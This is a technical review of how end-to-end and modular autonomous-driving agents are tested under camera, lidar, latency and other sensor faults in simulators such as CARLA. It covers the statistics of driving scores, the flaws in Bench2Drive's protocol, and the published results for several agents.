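A violation rate can mislead without route completion, because an agent that stops permanently after ten metres may have a rate of zero. Averaging the rates of single runs can also mislead, because one collision in a run that ends after 50 metres gives a rate of 20 per kilometre, which can dominate the average even across dozens of runs without violations. Dividing total violations by total kilometres is safer.

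Time to violation can be measured only in runs that contain a violation. If 5 out of 20 runs end in a violation after an average of 6 seconds, that average describes only a quarter of the runs, and the report has to include that share as well. Agents without faults also commit violations, so a comparison with the clean run from the same moment onwards is needed to show how many would have happened anyway.

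### Why identical runs end differently

A seed fixes CARLA's random choices but does not make a run fully repeatable. CARLA's *release 0.8.2* (2018) describes experiments as "reproducible, but not entirely deterministic".

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, measured how much repeated runs differed in CARLA 0.9.6. They staged six scenes at a T-junction, with cars and pedestrians following preset points, and ran each scene 1,000 times in synchronous mode with a fixed time-step. At each moment, they calculated the standard deviation of each car's and pedestrian's position across the runs. The largest standard deviation was 3 centimetres when two cars passed each other without touching, and 59 centimetres when a car hit a pedestrian. It stayed below 1 centimetre in every scene before any collision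 and with processor load at or below 75%.

The likely cause is the order in which the computer adds numbers. It rounds each result, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit. A game engine divides its work among many processor cores, and the order in which they finish can change from run to run, particularly when the computer is busy. A collision can turn a tiny difference into a large one, because a slightly different point of contact sends the car in another direction. The cars in this experiment had no camera, and a camera-based agent in closed loop may widen the gap further.

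Rare differences between repeated runs are easy to miss with only a few repeats. In an early trial by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly, but the other three were off by more than about 10 centimetres.

Small differences in position can lead to large differences in score. Bulat and colleagues ran one scene five times with the same traffic seed and got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision. This variation is a particular problem in fault tests because faults cause collisions, so scores may well vary more in faulty runs than in clean ones.

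Averages over many routes vary less than scores on single routes, but they still vary. According to the LEAD documentation, repeated evaluations typically differ by about 1 to 2 driving-score points on Bench2Drive and by 5 to 7 on Longest6 v2. If one clean and one faulty evaluation show a loss of 2 points on Bench2Drive or 6 on Longest6 v2, the fault may therefore not be the cause. *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation* (2022) recommends reporting the standard deviation of repeated runs, because an improvement is doubtful when the ranges of two agents largely overlap.

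### How many routes are enough?

Suppose an agent completes 80% of its routes successfully in clean runs and 60% with a fault. If all runs are independent, the 95% interval for the drop is approximately

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is the number of routes in each condition. With Bench2Drive's 220 routes, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.16/220 + 0.24/220) = 0.084, or about 8 points. The true drop probably lies between 12 and 28 points, so the fault clearly does harm. With ten routes, the margin is about 39 points, and the interval runs from a loss of 59 points to a gain of 19. The formula is crude for so few routes, but the conclusion holds: a fall from eight successes to six is no evidence of anything.

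Measuring smaller effects takes far more driving. To measure a fall from 80% to 75% with a margin of error of 5 points, the team would need about 530 different routes in each condition. Driving ten routes 53 times each would not be enough, because repeats average out random variation between runs but the result still depends on which ten routes the team chose.

Ten-route tests are nevertheless common, because closed-loop driving is slow. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tests five agents that adjust themselves during the drive to cope with heavy image noise. The adjustment raised the driving score of all five on Dev10, a set of ten Bench2Drive routes. However, where several configurations were available, the study reports the one with the best adapted score, which makes the gains less persuasive. If an adjustment has no effect and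 the experimenter may pick the better of two attempts, it will still beat the unadjusted run two times out of three by chance. It would be fairer to choose the configuration on one set of routes and report its score on another.

Pairing gets more information out of the same number of runs. The team drives every route twice with the same seed, once clean and once with the fault, and compares the outcomes route by route. Some routes are easy for the agent and some are nearly hopeless, and pairing removes this variation from the comparison. If b is the number of routes that the agent completes only in the clean run and c the number it completes only with the fault, then

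drop = (b − c)/n, with a margin of 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In the example with 220 routes, successes fall from 176 to 132. If the agent loses 50 routes and gains 6, pairing reduces the margin of error from about 8 points to about 6. With ten routes, the result is inconclusive even with pairing. If the agent loses two routes and gains none, both changes are in the same direction, but this would happen half the time by chance if losses and gains were equally likely.

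Blur hardly improves driving, so some of the six gained routes are probably ones where a rerun would have changed the outcome anyway. A second clean run of all 220 routes would show how many outcomes change without any fault. *Fail2Drive* also pairs its routes, with the same place and traffic within each pair.

Two networks trained in the same way from different seeds drive differently, so a test of whether a training method makes agents more robust must also account for this variation. *MOVER* compares a new planning method with a control in three pairs of trained agents, each driven on 220 routes. The new method won all three pairs, by 2, 1 and 5 routes. The average gain in driving score was 0.60 points, with a 95% interval from −0.47 to 1.67. Even if there were no real difference, one or the other method would win all three pairs a quarter of the time. *MOVER* therefore describes its gain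 as "consistent in sign but not statistically resolved".

### Pitfalls in Bench2Drive's own protocol

More runs do not help if the benchmark itself distorts the result. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) identifies three such distortions in Bench2Drive, each of which could hide or disguise the effect of a sensor fault.

The most serious problem concerns steering. Bench2Drive's default controller computes one steering angle towards a point about 4 metres ahead on the agent's path and another towards the next target point on the route. It uses the second angle whenever that angle is smaller or the tracking error is large. The rule was meant to smooth the driving, but in some scenarios it replaced the agent's own steering in more than half of all frames.

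Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this rule off for UniAD and VAD, two older camera-based agents, on the ten routes of Dev10. For comparison, they also tested a car that ignored its sensors, kept to 5 metres per second and steered towards the target points.

| Driver | Default score | Without the steering rule | Also with corrected target points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 26.06 |
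| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 59.32 |
| Car that ignores its sensors | 48.57 | – | – |

Most of UniAD's score came from the controller. The car that ignored its sensors came within five points of both agents and completed two of the ten routes successfully. In a fault test, an agent without working sensors can therefore score far above zero. If UniAD scored 48 with a black camera image, its relative drop would be only 10%, although it would be driving no better than a car without a camera. Including such a blind car in the test would show how much of an agent's score depends on its sensors.

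The second distortion comes from the target points. In the training data, the target point was usually about 5 metres ahead of the car. In the benchmark, the median distance was 64.6 metres for UniAD and 16.6 metres for VAD, and UniAD's target was behind the car in 13.7% of frames. Even a clean run therefore contained an unintended distribution shift. A route planner that always picks the first point more than 4.06 metres ahead, a threshold taken from the training data, fixes this.

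The third problem is Bench2Drive's comfort score, which divides each drive into one-second pieces and counts the share in which acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and turning stay within limits. A parked car always passes, while a moving car almost always fails, partly because the code is written for 10 readings per second when CARLA records 20, and mixes up degrees and radians. Across eight agents, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time spent standing still. A fault that made an agent stop in the road would therefore raise its comfort score. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the code and divided each route into 100 pieces of equal length instead, so that a stationary car scores zero. This reduced the correlation to 0.06. Researchers can recalculate the score from saved logs without repeating the drives.

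UniAD's loss of 34 points is too large to be chance, but VAD's gain of 7 points on ten routes could be, especially as its success rate stayed at 30%. The steering rule affects only agents that pass their path to the default controller, and of the eight, only UniAD and VAD did. The proposals are still sensible: the controller should never replace the agent's steering, target points should be like those in training, and the corrected score should be printed next to any older one obtained under the default rules.

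### Stopping or driving on

Bulat and colleagues object to the driving score itself. When the road ahead is blocked, an agent can score higher by pushing past the obstacle than by stopping, because the collision penalty may lower the score less than leaving the route unfinished.

Their alternative, the failure-boundary profile, varies one measured quantity and keeps the rest of the scene the same. In one series, two parked cars leave a gap that narrows in twelve steps from 3.64 metres to nothing. The ego vehicle is 1.84 metres wide, but the researchers count any gap under 2.30 metres as blocked, to allow for mirrors and a safety margin. At each width, they record how often the agent tries to pass (commitment) and how often it passes without contact (competence). The boundary for each measure is the width at which its rate crosses one half.

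TFv6, which uses a camera, lidar and radar, has its two boundaries at 2.82 and 2.84 metres, so it tries the gap at almost exactly the widths it can get through. BridgeDrive, which generates its path with a diffusion model, tries every gap, including the closed one, but usually passes cleanly only above 2.90 metres. In one run it pushed a parked car 55 metres.

To summarise such results, Bulat and colleagues define

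decision accuracy = ½ × (share of passable cases passed without contact + share of blocked cases in which the agent stops)

An agent that always stops scores 0.50, and one that never stops scores at most 0.50. The averages below cover the narrowing gap and two series of left turns across oncoming traffic, where the agent should sometimes wait.

| Agent | Driving score | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|
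| PDM-Lite (privileged, rule-based) | 79.8 | 0.74 |
| TFv6 | 75.5 | 0.60 |
| PlanT 2.0 (privileged, best of three versions) | 72.6 | 0.56 |
| BridgeDrive | 71.8 | 0.26 |
| HiP-AD | 70.4 | 0.44 |
| SimLingo | 63.0 | 0.28 |
| TransFuser++ | 59.5 | 0.49 |

BridgeDrive has the fourth-highest driving score and the lowest decision accuracy of any driving agent. It never stopped at a blocked gap, and it waited at only 3 of the 29 gaps in traffic that were too short to use. TransFuser++ stopped at every blocked gap and has the lowest driving score. At the blocked gaps, SimLingo drove into the parked cars every time and averaged 52.2 points, while the agents that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. BridgeDrive also drove into the parked cars every time, but averaged only 36.1.

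All these runs used working sensors, but the method would suit fault tests well. An experimenter could blur the camera and see whether the two boundaries move together. If competence got worse but commitment did not, the agent would be attempting gaps it could no longer judge. The labels would have to be chosen carefully, because stopping may be the right decision even on an open road when the camera image is black.

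The driving score still has some advantages over decision accuracy. It needs no agreement on what counts as blocked, whereas decision accuracy depends on the 2.30-metre limit and on a safety margin of half a second in traffic. When Bulat and colleagues varied these values, the best and worst agents kept their places but the middle of the ranking changed. Their summary is based on only three series of scenes, and many of the intervals overlap. Testing all seven agents took about 220 hours on one graphics processor, while dozens of agents already have a driving score on the same 220 routes. Average decision accuracy can also hide failures. When the researchers retrained a warehouse robot, its average rose from 0.34 to 0.50, but it no longer stopped at any blocked gap.

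The objection also applies less to a fault test than to a ranking, because a fault test compares an agent with itself. If the agent rams obstacles in both the clean and the faulty run, the effect on the score largely cancels out. But if the fault makes the agent ram obstacles it would otherwise stop for, the driving score may go up. The success rate would not reveal this change either, because both runs count as failures. Fault studies can keep the driving score for comparison and also use the same logs to count how often the agent stopped short of an obstacle and how often it hit one.

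## What happens when camera images degrade or stop arriving?

Some camera faults make an agent crash on many trips, while others make no measurable difference to its driving. Early experiments in CARLA showed this with agents whose only view of the road came from a single front camera.

Jha and colleagues used their fault injector, AVFI, on a neural network that had learned to drive by imitation and had a fixed time to complete each trip. When AVFI altered the camera images, the agent completed fewer trips and committed more traffic violations per kilometre, and both figures varied more between tests. In another experiment with intact images, delaying the agent's commands by up to two seconds also raised the violation rate considerably. The researchers called these results preliminary and published them only as charts, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its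 size.

### 2,700 drives with one camera

Ceccarelli and Secci ran a much larger experiment. Their agent marks five points of its intended path on each image, and a controller steers along them. It drove in CARLA's Town02, where every junction is a T-junction, among 50 vehicles and 30 pedestrians and in three kinds of weather. It made 50 straight trips, 50 with one turn and 50 longer ones with several turns, first with clean images and then with each of 17 camera failures. A trip failed if the car hit anything or took longer than it would at an average of 10 kilometres per hour. The 2,700 runs totalled about 80 hours of driving.

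With clean images, the agent had four collisions, all on the longest trips. It had five with a single dead pixel and six with banding (faint parallel stripes), and differences this small could easily be chance. The other failures ranged from harmless to disastrous:

| Effect on driving | Camera failures |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Banding, one dead pixel, two larger patterns of dead pixels |
| Varied | Image 50% too bright, missing colour filter, colour fringes, missing demosaicing, lost sharpness, dirt, ice, raindrops |
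| Worst | Black image, strong blur, noise, condensation, scratched lens |

Ceccarelli and Secci list one of the larger patterns, 200 scattered dead pixels, among the faults that the agent tolerated, but they also cite the collisions that occurred with it as evidence that a barely visible fault can affect driving.

The agent's training images included blur, noise, missing pixels and colour changes. This may be why it coped with dead pixels, but the training didn't protect it against blur or noise, perhaps because these were stronger in the tests than in training.

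Even with a black image, the agent completed some of the straight trips because it drove ahead and nothing was in the way. Under the intermediate faults, most collisions happened in turns, and the agent could usually still avoid a vehicle directly in front of it. Other trips failed without a collision, a few of them because the agent stopped for a vehicle about to cross its path and never set off again. The faults therefore rank differently by collisions than by completed trips.

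Tests on object detectors would not have predicted this ranking. Ceccarelli and Secci also applied the failures to recorded street photographs and tested six detectors on the results. Scratches lowered the average precision of the four single-camera detectors by only 2 to 6 points, yet a scratched lens was among the worst faults for the driving agent. Without the colour filter, most of the detectors fell below 10% precision, but the driving agent did better than with scratches. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the driving test used only one scratch picture, and the most harmful scratches reduced the same detectors to between 60% and 72%. Still, a driving agent has to find lane edges as well as cars, and a fault can disrupt one of these tasks but not the other.

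### Lost detail and false cues

Blur can make an agent fail in turns even when the car ahead remains visible. Suppose the 384-pixel-wide image covers a 90-degree view. A lane marking 15 centimetres wide and 10 metres away is then about 3 pixels wide, and a car at the same distance is about 35 pixels wide. Blur that averages over 12 pixels leaves the marking with about a quarter of its contrast, while the middle of the car keeps its full contrast. The agent can keep going without the marking on a straight road, but in a turn it needs the marking or the kerb to know how sharply to steer.

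A fault can also add something to the image. A bright scratch on the lens may look like a lane marking, but it stays in the same part of the image as the car moves. An agent that compared successive images could detect this, but Ceccarelli and Secci's agent processed each image separately.

False cues can also occur when the camera works properly. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) covers shadows, reflections and tyre marks that an agent may mistake for lane lines. In closed-loop simulations, such marks caused both openpilot and LMDrive, an agent built on a language model, to make wrong driving decisions. Cleaning or replacing the camera would not help, because the misleading marks are in the scene itself.

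### Newer agents under heavy noise

Degraded images still cause problems for agents with larger networks and more cameras. *RobustE2E* (2024) tested end-to-end agents under 17 types of natural corruption at five severity levels, mostly in open loop. Even small disturbances caused large planning failures, though the agents' perception outputs suffered most. The study also included closed-loop case studies, which can show that a corruption leads to bad driving but not how often.

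*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* reports closed-loop scores for agents under image noise at severity 5 of 5. The scores below are for the unmodified agents on Dev10, a set of ten Bench2Drive routes. TCP-traj is a version of the older agent TCP.

| Agent | Driving score, clean | Driving score, noisy | Successful routes | Routes with a collision |
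|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 89.0 | 68.6 | 7 → 4 | 2 → 4 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 | 40.6 | 6 → 1 | 2 → 8 |
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 | 38.7 | 3 → 3 | 5 → 7 |
| TCP-traj | 54.6 | 52.1 | 2 → 2 | 6 → 7 |

TransFuser++ also fell, from 73.4 to 50.0, even though it has a lidar as well as cameras. With only ten routes, most of the changes in successes and collisions could be due to chance. SparseDriveV2's increase from two routes with collisions to eight is the least likely to be.

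A high score with clean images did not guarantee a high score with noisy ones. SparseDriveV2 had the second-highest score with clean images, but noise cut that score by about half, leaving it below TCP-traj. TCP-traj's small loss does not indicate robustness, because it completed only two of the ten routes successfully even with clean images, so its performance had little room to fall.

SimLingo, the only vision-language agent in the table, lost about 20 points with noise but still had the highest noisy score. It also had the highest clean score, and results from one such agent on ten routes aren't enough to tell whether its language model helped.

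SimLingo can comment on its driving in words, but a commentary that doesn't mention a fault is weak evidence that the camera is working. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) found that vision-language models can recognise corrupted images but acknowledge the corruption only when asked about it directly. They tested answers to questions rather than driving.

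### Blank cameras and wrong positions

An agent with several cameras can lose some of them and still see the road ahead. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) tested this with an agent called BridgeAD on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded real drives:

| Images available | Average path error | Planned paths with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| All cameras | 0.59 m | 0.09% |
| Front camera only | 0.68 m | 0.22% |
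| None (blank images) | 2.76 m | 1.83% |

Without its side and rear views, BridgeAD's path error grew by only 9 centimetres, but its collision rate more than doubled. The test probably understates how much the missing views matter, because in open loop the car never faces the consequences of a bad lane change. The test also makes blank images look harmless, because it counts a collision only if the short planned path itself runs into something. More than 98% of the paths planned from blank images hit nothing.

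*Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a University of Waterloo thesis, reports that UniAD detected nothing when cameras failed, while ST-P3, another camera-based agent, detected objects that were not there. An agent that detects nothing may drive on as if the road were empty, while one with false detections may brake unnecessarily. A safety monitor that looks for implausible objects could catch false detections but would not catch missed objects.

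An agent may also misinterpret images because another input is wrong. If it combines images over time, it has to know how far the car moved between them. In the nuScenes tests of the test-time adaptation study, UniAD's average path error was 1.38 metres with the strongest image noise, but 1.62 metres with the mildest motion blur combined with position errors of about 20 centimetres and heading errors of about half a degree. The error rose to 4.05 metres with the strongest blur, position errors of about 4 metres and heading errors of 10 degrees. The test didn't separate the effect of the blur from that of the position errors, and collision rates were similar under strong noise and the mildest combination. The results still suggest that a fault test limited to the pixels can miss a serious weakness.

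### Late images

A sharp image that arrives late can be as dangerous as a blurred one. With a delay of 300 milliseconds, a car travelling at 10 metres per second has moved 3 metres since the camera took the picture.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second when a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Without a delay, it stops in 8.3 metres. With a 0.3-second delay, it travels 3 metres before braking begins and hits the pedestrian at 4 metres per second.

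In a turn, the same delay makes the car start steering 3 metres too late. If it then follows the right curve without correcting its position, its whole path is shifted 3 metres forward. After a turn through an angle θ, the car is 3 × sin θ metres to the side of its intended line. The offset is zero on a straight road, 1.5 metres after a 30-degree bend, and 3 metres (nearly the width of a lane) after a right-angle turn. The agent will try to correct the error, but each correction is also late.

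CARLA's synchronous mode hides an agent's processing delay because simulated time stops while the agent computes. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes a way to simulate that delay. If the agent needs longer than one simulation step, the client skips the decisions the agent would have missed and keeps sending the previous command. With steps of 0.05 seconds, an agent that needs 0.23 seconds skips four decisions and holds its old command for five frames.

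Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, used a similar method on all 220 Bench2Drive routes. SWIFT is a camera-based agent with six views. The researchers held back each command for a fixed time while the car continued with the previous steering, throttle and brake. They ran each delay with three seeds and reported these averages:

| Delay | Distance at 10 m/s | Driving score | Success rate |
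|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 80.3 | 56.4% |
| 100 ms | 1 m | 75.6 | 52.1% |
| 500 ms | 5 m | 50.2 | 16.7% |
| 1,000 ms | 10 m | 11.3 | 0.9% |

The loss at 100 milliseconds is small but unlikely to be due to chance, because the best of the three delayed scores was almost 4 points below the worst score without a delay.

The longer delays made SWIFT's commands both late and less frequent. SWIFT made each decision only after the previous command had taken effect, so a delay of 500 milliseconds reduced it to two decisions per second. At 10 metres per second, the car travelled 5 metres between capturing an image and acting on it, then another 5 metres before the next command took effect. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, SWIFT kept its usual rate of ten decisions per second, so the loss at that delay should come from lateness alone.

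Another agent failed much sooner. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), several versions of a driving network completed 92% to 100% of their routes in CARLA with delays of up to 100 milliseconds. At 150 milliseconds, collisions rose sharply. At 200 milliseconds, the networks completed at most 8% of the routes and collided on at least 83%. The percentages suggest about twelve runs per setting, which is too few to pinpoint the delay at which performance drops sharply, but the drop by 200 milliseconds is large enough to be convincing.

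Feedback may explain why the decline is so sudden. In a very simple model, x is the car's distance from the centre of its lane, and the agent reduces it at a rate proportional to the distance it last saw:

x′(t) = −k · x(t − τ)

Here τ is the delay and k describes how strongly the agent corrects. If kτ is below about 0.37, the car returns smoothly to the centre. Between 0.37 and 1.57, it swings from side to side but settles. Above 1.57, it corrects so late that each swing is larger than the last. With k = 5 per second, the swings start to grow once the delay exceeds 0.31 seconds, and with k = 10, once it exceeds 0.16 seconds. Real steering is more complicated, but the model shows how a few extra hundredths of a second can turn a harmless wobble into a crash. It also suggests that an agent that corrects more gently can tolerate a longer delay, so no single limit is safe for all agents.

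SWIFT takes about 110 milliseconds per decision on two powerful graphics processors, so 75.6 is a more realistic score for it than 80.3. Slower agents benefit far more from the stopped clock. Wang, Yang and colleagues list driving scores of 79.3 for UniDrive-WM, which needs 2.5 seconds per decision, and 71.4 for Raw2Drive, which needs 0.6 seconds. Neither published score includes the effect of that delay.

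Computing time is only part of the delay on a real vehicle. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested an agent called DriveVA against a deadline of 1.2 seconds. Its median computing time met the deadline, but the slowest 5% of its plans missed it once the measurement included the time to bring the images in and send the plan out. Delays of half a second or more are therefore realistic. In *DrivingBench* (2026), where general-purpose vision-language models drove a real Toyota Corolla, the quickest model typically took 4.9 seconds to issue a new motion command. Although the car was travelling very slowly, it moved about 4 metres between the model's last image and the moment the command was accepted.

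### Old images with fresh commands

A stale image does less harm if the agent can still act promptly on other information. SWIFT has a slow network that summarises images from at least one second ago and a fast network that also receives the current images. In a separate test, Wang, Yang and colleagues blocked the current images, so the agent's newest view of the road was 1.0 to 1.9 seconds old. Its driving score fell by 10.8 points, compared with 69 points with the one-second command delay.

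The agent still had its current speed and route, and it still issued a new command every tenth of a second. Its slow network had also learned to predict the next two seconds. This was enough for much ordinary driving, but the agent handled sudden events less well when it couldn't see them. On the routes that test emergency braking, its success rate fell from 88% to 62%.

On the open-loop benchmark NAVSIM, SWIFT's score without current images fell as its stored images aged, from 90.8 out of 100 when the newest was fresh to 89.0 when it was one second old and 83.8 when it was two seconds old. The second drop was almost three times as large as the first, perhaps because the agent had trained only with images that were 1.0 or 1.5 seconds old. An agent without this kind of memory or training would probably get worse sooner.

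### Brief and permanent faults

Ceccarelli and Secci kept each camera failure active for the whole trip, and the delays in the SWIFT test also lasted the whole route. After a brief fault, clean images return, but the car may no longer be able to recover.

Suppose the camera image freezes just as the road begins to curve with a radius of 30 metres, and the car continues straight at 10 metres per second. The car is 15 centimetres off its line after 0.3 seconds, 1.6 metres after one second, and about 6 metres after two seconds. The agent can easily correct the 15-centimetre error, but at 6 metres the car has probably left the road. On a straight, empty road, a two-second freeze might do no harm.

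Unlike a permanent fault, a brief one may miss every turn on the route. Ceccarelli and Secci's runs lasted 107 seconds on average. If a run that long contains one five-second turn, a one-second blackout at a random moment overlaps with the turn only about 6% of the time. A tester who injects short faults at random may therefore conclude that they are harmless when almost none of them occurred at a difficult moment. Injecting them at the start of turns, or as a pedestrian steps out, would require far fewer runs, but the results would measure the danger at those moments rather than the average danger per trip.

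Missing frames can affect driving even after the images return. In the modular stack examined in *ADPerf* (2025), the tracking module deletes an obstacle after more than one second without a detection. If the obstacle reappears, the stack treats it as new and has no record of its earlier positions, so the prediction module predicts its path poorly. The next detections don't match that path, which makes the planner restart repeatedly. Replanning takes so much computing time that the car freezes. *ADPerf* caused the dropped frames by altering lidar data until perception slowed down, but a camera outage that left the tracker without detections for more than a second could start the same sequence. For such a stack, an outage of 1.1 seconds may be much worse than one of 0.9 seconds, even though the car travels only 2 metres further during the longer outage.

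## What happens when the lidar fails, and does a second sensor help?

A lidar measures the distance to each surface, which a camera can only estimate, and it works as well at night as at noon. Unlike a lidar, a camera can read the colour of a traffic light. Having both sensors doesn't always keep an agent driving safely when one of them fails. In the ten-route test described above, heavy image noise lowered TransFuser++'s driving score by about a third, although its lidar still worked perfectly. The outcome depends on how the agent combines data from the two sensors and whether its software can detect that one is faulty.

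### How TransFuser combines its sensors

*Multi-Modal Fusion Transformer for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2021) introduced the original TransFuser. Chitta, Prakash and colleagues (2022), in *TransFuser*, describe a stronger version with three cameras. It turns the lidar points into a map seen from above, 32 metres long and 32 metres wide, and joins the three camera images into one wide picture. One network processes the picture and another the map. At four stages along the way, they exchange information through a mechanism called attention:

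1. TransFuser reduces the picture to a grid of 22 × 5 cells and the lidar map to 8 × 8, which makes 174 cells in all. Each cell holds a list of numbers, its features, that describe one part of the scene.
2. From each cell's features it computes three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v.
3. It compares the query of each cell i with the key of every cell j and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. In the formula, D is the length of a key vector:

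   w(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √D) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √D)

4. It averages the values of all 174 cells with these weights, passes the average through a small network and adds the result to the features that cell i already had.

After the last stage, TransFuser condenses each stream into 512 numbers and adds the two lists. Another network turns the sum into four points on the planned path.

Attention allows any cell to draw on any other, so a traffic light on the far side of a junction can influence how the agent treats a crossing car nearby. Chitta and colleagues compared it with two simpler designs. Late fusion processes each stream separately and adds the results at the end. Geometric fusion links each lidar cell only with the pixels that show the same spot. They also built a camera-only version of TransFuser. All of these agents drove the Longest6 routes with healthy sensors:

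| Agent | Driving score | Route completion | Vehicle collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 37.3 | 95.2% | 3.66 |
| Late fusion | 22.5 | 83.3% | 4.63 |
| Geometric fusion | 27.3 | 91.1% | 4.64 |
| TransFuser | 47.3 | 93.4% | 2.45 |

Both simpler fusion agents scored lower than the agent without a lidar, so adding a second sensor doesn't guarantee better driving, even when both sensors work. But the camera-only agent kept the attention layers, with a fixed grid of position numbers in place of the lidar map, so the table doesn't show that lidar data made driving worse.

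### Why a damaged stream still affects the plan

Attention weights depend on what the features contain, and the formula has no term for whether the sensor that produced them works. Suppose a cell draws on only two others, one from the camera and one from the lidar. Each has a value of 1 if it indicates a car ahead and 0 otherwise. If their scores are 2 and 1, these convert to weights of 0.73 and 0.27. When there is a car ahead and both sensors work, both values are 1, and so is their weighted average.

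Suppose mud now hides the car from the camera, so the camera's value drops to 0. If the camera's score stays at 2, the average falls to 0.27, although the lidar still registers the car. A lower score for the muddy cell would keep the average higher, but clean training data contain no muddy cells from which the network could learn to lower it. Glare might even produce stronger features and raise the score to 3, which would reduce the average to 0.12.

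Lower attention weights would not completely remove the damaged data either, because in step 4 every cell keeps its old features, even if they are damaged, and the final sum includes both streams in full.

Some of TransFuser's hand-written rules also depend on the lidar. If the car has stood still for 55 seconds, the controller makes it creep forward at up to 4 metres per second for 1.5 seconds, unless there are lidar points in a small area just ahead. If the lidar returned no points, that area would always appear empty, and the car could creep into an obstacle. The car might never set off again if dirt on the sensor caused false returns there. Both outcomes follow from the rule, but Chitta and colleagues did not test these faults.

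### A modular stack without its lidar

Autoware, an open-source modular stack, uses a Kalman filter to combine measurements from its position sensors, weighting each by its expected error. *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* (2025) tested how well this works in CARLA. Matos (2025) gives further details of these experiments in *Simulating the effects of sensor failures on autonomous vehicles*.

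Autoware drove a van along one route in CARLA's Town10. A script altered or blocked data from the lidar, the satellite receiver or one of three outputs of the inertial sensor: rotation rate (from the gyroscope), acceleration and orientation. The camera did not work in this version of Autoware, so the researchers left it out and ignored traffic lights. The lidar was therefore the only sensor that could detect other road users.

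Each fault began at one of five points and lasted until the end of the run. The points were a straight road, a stop sign with a crossing car, a right turn, a pedestrian crossing and a junction where traffic from the right had priority. Autoware completed all 25 runs with ordinary sensor noise. The 50 runs with faults gave these results, five for each combination:

| Data affected | Severe noise | Runs with severe noise | Runs without the data |
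|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Points off by 2–10% of their distance | 5 timeouts | 5 collisions |
| Rotation rate | Off by 5–50% | 3 collisions, 1 lane departure, 1 timeout | 5 completed |
| Acceleration | Off by 5–50% | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| Orientation | Off by about 11 degrees | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| Satellite position | Off by about 20 m | 5 completed | 5 completed |

A timeout means that the van did not reach its destination within three minutes. With a noisy lidar the van stopped, which was at least safe, but with a silent lidar it kept driving until it hit a vehicle or a pedestrian.

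The gyroscope showed the opposite pattern, with no harm from missing data and severe harm from noisy data. Autoware completed none of the 25 repeated runs with noisy data. Fourteen ended in collisions, five in lane departures and six in timeouts.

The Kalman filter helps to explain the difference. In its simplest form, it combines two measurements x₁ and x₂ with expected errors σ₁ and σ₂ as

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

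Autoware finds its position mainly by matching lidar points to a stored 3D map. If the expected error is 0.1 metres for this match and 2 metres for the satellite receiver, the filter gives the satellite position a weight of 0.25%, so a 20-metre satellite error moves the estimate by 5 centimetres. This protection depends on realistic expected errors. If the filter's settings put the satellite error at 0.1 metres as well, the same fault would move the estimate by 10 metres.

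When the gyroscope stops sending data, the filter skips the missing values, and frequent map matches keep the heading correct. Noisy values still enter the filter and turn the estimated heading the wrong way between matches. When the lidar stops sending data, the car loses both map matches and obstacle detections. Autoware has health checks that can slow or stop the car when a sensor drops out, but they did not prevent any of the five collisions. A simple timer might have. If it started braking after 0.3 seconds without lidar data, a car moving at 10 metres per second would travel 3 metres before braking began.

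The collisions that happened when the lidar was silent are convincing evidence because their cause is plain. The successes are weaker evidence. If a fault made 45% of runs fail, five successes in a row would still occur about 5% of the time. The tests of the five starting points also overlap, because a fault that begins at the first point is still active at the other four. The route also ran between buildings, which suit map matching. The researchers point out that Autoware may depend much more on the satellite receiver on an open motorway.

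### Camera and lidar faults in Apollo

Because Autoware's camera did not work, these experiments could not show whether a camera compensates for a bad lidar. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested Baidu Apollo, an industrial modular stack that uses both sensors. Its method, FADE, injected 16 kinds of camera fault and 8 kinds of lidar fault. The tests ran in the SORA-SVL simulator rather than CARLA, so the figures are not comparable with CARLA driving scores.

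FADE first runs a scenario without a fault and discards it if Apollo breaks a safety rule. It then injects the same fault with several random settings, such as different angles for a tilted lidar. A genetic algorithm recombines and alters the settings that brought the car closest to a collision or furthest from its fault-free path. The search ends when the four best settings stay the same for three rounds. FADE counts a scenario as a violation if more than five of the settings tried made Apollo collide, speed, run a red light, block other traffic or fail to arrive.

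Tian and colleagues generated 100 scenarios for each fault and repeated the whole procedure ten times. The table gives the average number of violations per 100 scenarios for half of the camera faults and all of the lidar faults:

| Camera fault | Violations | Lidar fault | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34.2 | Rotated sensor | 95.0 |
| Colour noise from the image processor | 33.3 | Shifted sensor | 90.6 |
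| Overexposure | 28.1 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
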